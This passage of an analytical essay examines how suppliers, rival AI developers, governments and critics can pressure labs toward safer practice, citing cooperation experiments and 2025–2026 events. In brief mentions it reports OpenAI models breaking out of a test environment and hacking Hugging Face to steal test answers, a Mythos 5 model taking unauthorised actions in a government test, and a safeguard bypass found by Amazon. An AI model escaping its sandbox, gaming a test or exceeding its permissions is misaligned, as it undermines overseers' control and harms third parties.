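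Other suppliers have closer ties to Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor, and Epoch AI describes deals in which Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data centre company, stops paying. A supplier that cut Anthropic off might therefore lose a customer, part of its investment and the money it had guaranteed. The cloud companies' ordinary terms forbid various illegal and harmful uses, but forbidding those uses is very different from checking how carefully a customer trains and tests its models.

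A large customer has some bargaining power as well. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). It could in principle rent compute from SpaceX only on the condition that SpaceX's AI division adopts better safety practices. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has tried this, and a company short of compute is in a weak position to make demands. For now, Anthropic's rent gives SpaceX, a competitor, more money to spend on its own models.

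### Refusing to sell a model

The input that a developer does control is access to its own model. Anthropic used this power against other companies three times in 2025:

| Date | Who lost access to Claude | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June | Windsurf, which sold a coding assistant | OpenAI was expected to buy it |
| July | OpenAI | Its staff had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products |
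| September | Companies more than 50% owned by firms from China or other places where Anthropic does not sell | National security, and the risk that they would use Claude to improve competing models |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the decision to restrict Windsurf's access by saying it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was planning to buy Windsurf. Anthropic was also promoting its own coding product to the same customers. When OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

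After cutting off OpenAI, Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This makes sense, because blocking safety tests would have reduced the public good. But it also means Anthropic deliberately left safety out of the dispute.

The September ban comes closest to a penalty for creating risk. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force the banned companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, which might use Claude for military purposes. A follower in Jena could avoid exclusion by contributing more, but a Chinese-owned developer could not escape the ban by improving its safety work, because the ban depends on who owns the company.

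The ban shows that a developer can afford to refuse customers. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when the company's annualised revenue was about $5 billion. A developer acting alone also faces less legal risk than a group of competitors, whose joint refusal could be an illegal boycott.

The bigger problem is that the developers whose restraint matters most have their own models. OpenAI released GPT-5 nine days after losing access to Claude. Windsurf depended much more on Claude, but it mainly sold a product built on other companies' models. Losing access therefore does the most damage to companies with little influence over the main risks.

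These companies also have substitutes, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't take a model back once users have downloaded it. The best open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, but this doesn't matter for every task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a test of several models on a few software vulnerabilities that its Fable 5 model had found. It reports that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same ones.

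Closing off this substitute would be difficult. Rigsby's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argue that wide access to models strengthens American innovation. Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips or compute to companies that run open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in keeping those models available.

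### Early access as a reward

A developer can also favour careful companies instead of refusing careless ones. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, access to its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It has not released the model to the public.

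This access is a valuable reward with few substitutes. However, Anthropic does not appear to have ever granted or withdrawn it because of how safely a partner develops its own AI. It describes the partners as trusted organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work, but a company can be very good at protecting its software and still release a dangerous model.

The nearest link to AI safety is a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has invited companies outside Glasswing to join the work, and has not made access to Mythos depend on adopting the scale.

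It could do so in future, but the threat to remove a partner would be weak. Billions of people use software from Google and Microsoft, so if either lost access to Mythos and left a serious flaw unfixed, the public would suffer more than the company's AI division. Anthropic also buys compute from both companies and might not want to offend them. In Jena, a leader who could reward followers raised contributions far less than one who could exclude them.

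Anthropic does not fully control who is rewarded with access to its models. The US government forced it to withdraw Mythos 5 altogether and then, from late June, decided which organisations could use the model.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

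Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the government asked Anthropic to take the models down and, according to a source at the company, gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic did not comply, and at about 5:30 p.m. it received a letter placing both models under export controls.

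The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved.

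This penalty met all the conditions. Anthropic needed permission to sell its best models, only the government could give it, and the government does not depend on the revenue. No rival developer has power comparable to the government's.

The penalty also changed behaviour. Anthropic trained a new filter that, it reports, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with government testers, and compute for their research. One person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI, though not under export controls, agreed on 26 June to the administration's request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers for a time.

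It is much less clear that the government picked the right target. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic also reports that the government's own testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

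Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the risk. The government did not publish its order, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Still, if weaker models on sale at the time could do the same things, withdrawing one model did little to protect the public.

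The government's motives are also in doubt. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank, Anthropic would not loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to a US company. Anthropic had tried to restrict how a customer used its models, and the customer was powerful enough to retaliate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history makes it hard to tell whether the June order was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

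Other developers have clearly learned from this to take calls from the White House seriously. But if they think a careful company is as likely to lose its model as a careless one, the threat gives them no reason to be careful. This corresponds to an error rate of 50% in the earlier example of mistaken fines, at which no fine is large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

Amazon, as Anthropic's main cloud provider, supplied computing that Anthropic badly needed. As far as is publicly known, Amazon did not threaten to withhold it during the episode, and took its report to the government instead. Whatever its contract allowed, Amazon had far less to lose by phoning the government than by cutting off one of its largest customers.

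The order also had drawbacks for the government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that it gave customers abroad a reason not to rely on American AI. In August, Senate Democrats claimed that the administration's unclear rules had led more US companies to use cheaper Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). It's difficult to know how many customers switched because of the rules rather than the price, but the US government has less power over the developers they moved to.

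### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also required officials to work out how the voluntary reviews would operate. On 4 August, they presented the result at the White House to a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and said they would not publish it.

Nolan gathered the main points from people who knew about the meeting. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and could threaten national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either term. A developer may submit such a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a secure environment, and even the developer's own employees have limited access. The list of "trusted partners" who can use the most powerful models early is also secret.

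A few smaller companies attended the meeting, but Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the administration generally left small and open-source developers out of its discussions. According to the article, some of these developers may not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it. They also worry that customers will prefer models with the government's approval, which would give the large developers another advantage.

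On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration has kept it secret. In early November it refused to give the non-profit Protect Democracy key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

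It is reasonable to keep some of this secret, because a published list of the tests for hacking skills could help a developer train a model to hide those skills, or show attackers what to look for. But that doesn't justify making developers guess whether the framework covers their models. Followers in Jena could see what their leader gave, and they matched it closely. A small developer that can't see the rules has no such guide and may spend its limited safety budget on the wrong things.

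The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, a developer could avoid review by releasing its model's weights, and nobody could then withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

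## AI developers: public criticism and appeals to government

A developer that can't expel its rivals or cut off their chips can still criticise them in public. Criticism is easy and needs nobody's permission, but it takes no money from its target. If the rivals ignore it, the developer can also ask the government to impose a penalty that the developer can't.

### Disapproval without a fine

*Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2003) tested whether disapproval raises contributions when it doesn't affect earnings. Students at Purdue University in the United States and in Lyon, France, played in groups of four. Each player received 20 points per round, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every group member. They played ten ordinary rounds, then ten in which they could respond to each other's contributions,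 then ten more ordinary rounds.

In the middle ten rounds, each member could give each of the others up to ten points. In some groups, each point fined the recipient 10% of their earnings for the round and cost the sender money. In other groups, the points were free to send and only expressed disapproval.

| Type of points | Groups | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Average contribution, rounds 11–20 |
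|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 12 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Disapproval only | 11 | 6.6 | 9.0 |

For the first five rounds, disapproval worked about as well as fines, but by round 20 contributions were significantly higher with fines. Earnings rose immediately in the groups that used disapproval, while the cost of fines at first outweighed the gain from higher contributions. By the last five of these rounds, earnings were similar.

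Starting a new phase is unlikely to explain the early rise in giving by itself. No group played the middle ten rounds without points, so the new phase could have caused some of the rise. But when another phase started after round 20 and members could no longer send points, all 23 groups gave less than before.

Disapproval seems to work only when it comes from more than one member. Members who received even one point of fines tended to give more in the next round, but those who received disapproval tended to give more only if they got over 15 of the 30 possible points, and no member could send more than 10. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to disapproval when they can see that the others broadly agree, whereas one determined punisher can keep contributions high. They are cautious about claiming cause and effect, since low contributors tend to give more in the next round anyway.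 If they are right, a leader who can criticise but not fine needs others to join in the criticism.

### When nothing follows the criticism

Ten rounds give people little time to learn that disapproval is harmless. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) had 56 groups of Canadian students play a very similar game for 40 rounds. Contributions in the groups with disapproval rose until the seventh round and then declined, even as members sent more and more disapproval. Contributions in the groups with fines kept rising. Over the last seven rounds, groups with fines gave about 33 points more per round than groups with disapproval, out of a possible 80. Groups with disapproval gave about the same as groups with neither.

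The comparison with groups that had neither is imprecise. Its margin of error is about 5 points per player either way, so disapproval could still have had a modest lasting effect. Chance differences between groups also seem to have been large. The groups that wrote down their disapproval without anybody else seeing it started with the highest contributions, which Sparks and colleagues suspect was a fluke. The steady decline under disapproval is stronger evidence that its effect wears off.

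Sparks and colleagues attribute the decline to learning. Outside the laboratory, disapproval is often a warning of something worse, such as losing a partner or facing a formal penalty. Participants take the warning seriously at first and stop when they learn that nothing follows.

Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) compared monetary and non-monetary rewards and sanctions. All four raised contributions, but fines raised them most and non-monetary sanctions least. In *Punish and Voice*, groups that could both fine members and send messages about how to behave were giving 14.5 points after several rounds, compared with 10.7 with fines alone and 9.9 with messages alone (p = 0.07). Criticism may therefore have the most effect when a penalty can follow.

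### Rivals' staff against xAI

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, a report on how the developer tested the model for safety. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) calls such cards an industry standard. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes two safety researchers at rival companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that other developers, including China's DeepSeek, usually publish these reports, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's failure to do so "reckless".

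About five weeks later, xAI published the missing report, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August. In a framework with the same date, xAI (2025) explained how it would manage the risks of malicious use and loss of control. It also published reports on later models, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April.

The timing suggests that the criticism helped, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It had released a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, so the final version was already late. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models also began to apply on 2 August. California's new law on frontier AI is an even more likely reason for xAI's next framework, which is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. In that framework, xAI (2025) states that it complies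 with the law.

The documents also probably did little to make xAI's models safer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the August framework would reduce risk very little. Critics had complained about a missing report, and xAI could answer them by publishing one without spending much more on safety.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, tries to apply this pressure regularly. Its AI Safety Index grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very capable AI. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. The table compares the companies' scores with those in *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

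| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies in both editions improved slightly. The seven-company average rose by only 0.07 points because xAI's score fell by almost half, despite its new reports. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to its decisions about releasing models.

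There is little evidence that any company changed its practices because of a grade. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). He also noted that more than half of the companies now answer its survey, while almost none did at first. But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success. Answering the survey doesn't make a model safer, though it does help a company's grade because taking part is one of the indicators. The number of companies answering has also stopped growing, with five in each of the last two editions.

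Several companies published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Anthropic still got the highest grade, although it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

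A company can also dispute the grader's standards. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. Axios noted that several reviewers are prominent advocates of strong action on AI risk. When the December 2025 edition came out, xAI replied to a request for comment with an apparently automated message, "Legacy media lies", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

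### Why a competitor's criticism counts for less

A rival's criticism is easier to dismiss, because the critic may gain customers if people believe it. In the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, members who gave little were more likely than others to fine those who gave a lot, probably to reduce their earnings. This pattern mostly disappeared when members could only express disapproval through points that did not affect earnings. Public criticism of a business can hurt it financially, so it is open to the same suspicion as a fine.

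In August 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies, itself included, and favour smaller ones. His answer is reasonable, since many of the rules Anthropic supported exempt small companies, but outsiders cannot observe a company's motives.

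A critic's motive matters less when people can check the criticism for themselves. Anyone could see in July 2025 that Grok 4 had no system card, whatever Barak and Marks stood to gain. The criticism also came from staff at two companies, and journalists repeated it, which fits the finding that disapproval needs some agreement to work. A rival would find it harder to convince the public that a company's published tests were too easy, or that the company had ignored the results.

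### Two companies pause

An AI developer that pauses its own training is contributing itself, rather than using criticism to ask others to contribute. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

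OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and monitor its models more closely. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and says the security work was very costly and caused great delay. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI also wanted to prepare for similar developments at other companies (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

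About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It did so after two incidents of its own, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX do not seem to have disclosed a similar pause since.

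These pauses resemble leading by example, since nobody threatened either company with a penalty for continuing. But Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI. It could have known about OpenAI's pause, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mentioned in late July, but Anthropic's own incidents gave it enough reason to stop. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and another hack could have been very expensive, so part of this safety work may have paid for itself.

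Other developers could not easily tell how much the two companies had contributed, either. Unlike followers in the laboratory, rivals heard most of the details from the companies themselves, after the pauses had begun. Both companies asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to review the incidents, but such a review may not confirm how much training stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

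### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories are not asking any company to slow down now.

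The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. These were almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of the staff counted for Google. The blog also notes that xAI is conspicuously absent. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in a first-day copy of the list, nearly a quarter of them anonymous.

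Some commentators credited the statement with the two training pauses. This seems doubtful for OpenAI, which had begun halting some work immediately after the breach. The breach could easily have caused both OpenAI's pause and the surge of support for the statement.

In the same week, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for AI to be widely available, and Amodei called for mandatory safety tests. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that a few days earlier, OpenAI had signed Nvidia's letter supporting open-weight models. OpenAI therefore supported both a way to slow development and the release of models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

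### Voting for a punisher

The statement resembles a group's vote to create a punisher. Each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, so its employees ask for an authority that could make every company slow down. Experiments suggest that people will support such an authority. Masclet and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Toshio Yamagishi in which members voluntarily paid for a system of sanctions, which raised contributions. This is surprising because the system was itself a public good that members could have left others to pay for.

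But signing the statement was a much smaller sacrifice than paying for sanctions, and people are more willing to support a penalty when it is free, as the votes on exclusion in Magdeburg showed. Companies that endorse the idea of a brake may oppose a specific one that would delay their next model.

Voters in Magdeburg also knew what they were voting for, and the result applied to the whole group. The statement doesn't specify a penalty or when a slowdown should begin. The companies' own earlier calls for a pause were equally vague, and didn't define what would start or end it, or who would decide. The Future of Life Institute notes that the pause would take effect only if several companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms.

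These conditions protect a company from pausing alone, much like the minimum number of members in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment. But the experiment specified that number and what each member would earn, and its players could vote the agreement into force. Employees of American companies can't bind their own employers, let alone Chinese developers.

A government does not compete with AI developers for customers, so its officials, like the elected monitors in Uganda, can penalise a company without taking its business. This is one advantage it has over a rival developer as a punisher. But officials can have other motives, and the disputed export controls on Anthropic's models showed how much doubt those motives can cause.

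### State laws with fines

Some American states had created penalties before the statement appeared. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law. None of the three states seems to have announced a fine under these laws.

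A $1 million fine is very little for a leading developer. In August, Kahn relayed a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine may be enough to make a company publish a framework, since writing one costs little, especially if a violation would also bring bad publicity. It is unlikely to make a company pause, because delaying an important model by a few weeks could cost far more.

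The laws could also encourage vaguer promises. A developer that promises to pause at a precise threshold risks a fine if it carries on, but it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise only to consider appropriate measures. The Future of Life Institute criticises weaker pause pledges and missing numerical thresholds. Both would reduce the risk of a fine, although this does not show that fear of fines caused them. Setting the threshold in law would avoid this problem.

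The sponsors of these laws do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked developers to start negotiating a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification. They still want governments to act, but expect AI to advance faster than legislation. Their request came five weeks after employees had asked the government to help build a way to slow AI development.

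Such an agreement would let developers act without waiting for Congress. But the sponsors proposed no penalty for breaking it, and competitors who agree to slow down together risk an antitrust lawsuit. The White House Joint Commitment later that month also lacked a clear penalty, and it contained no agreement to slow down.
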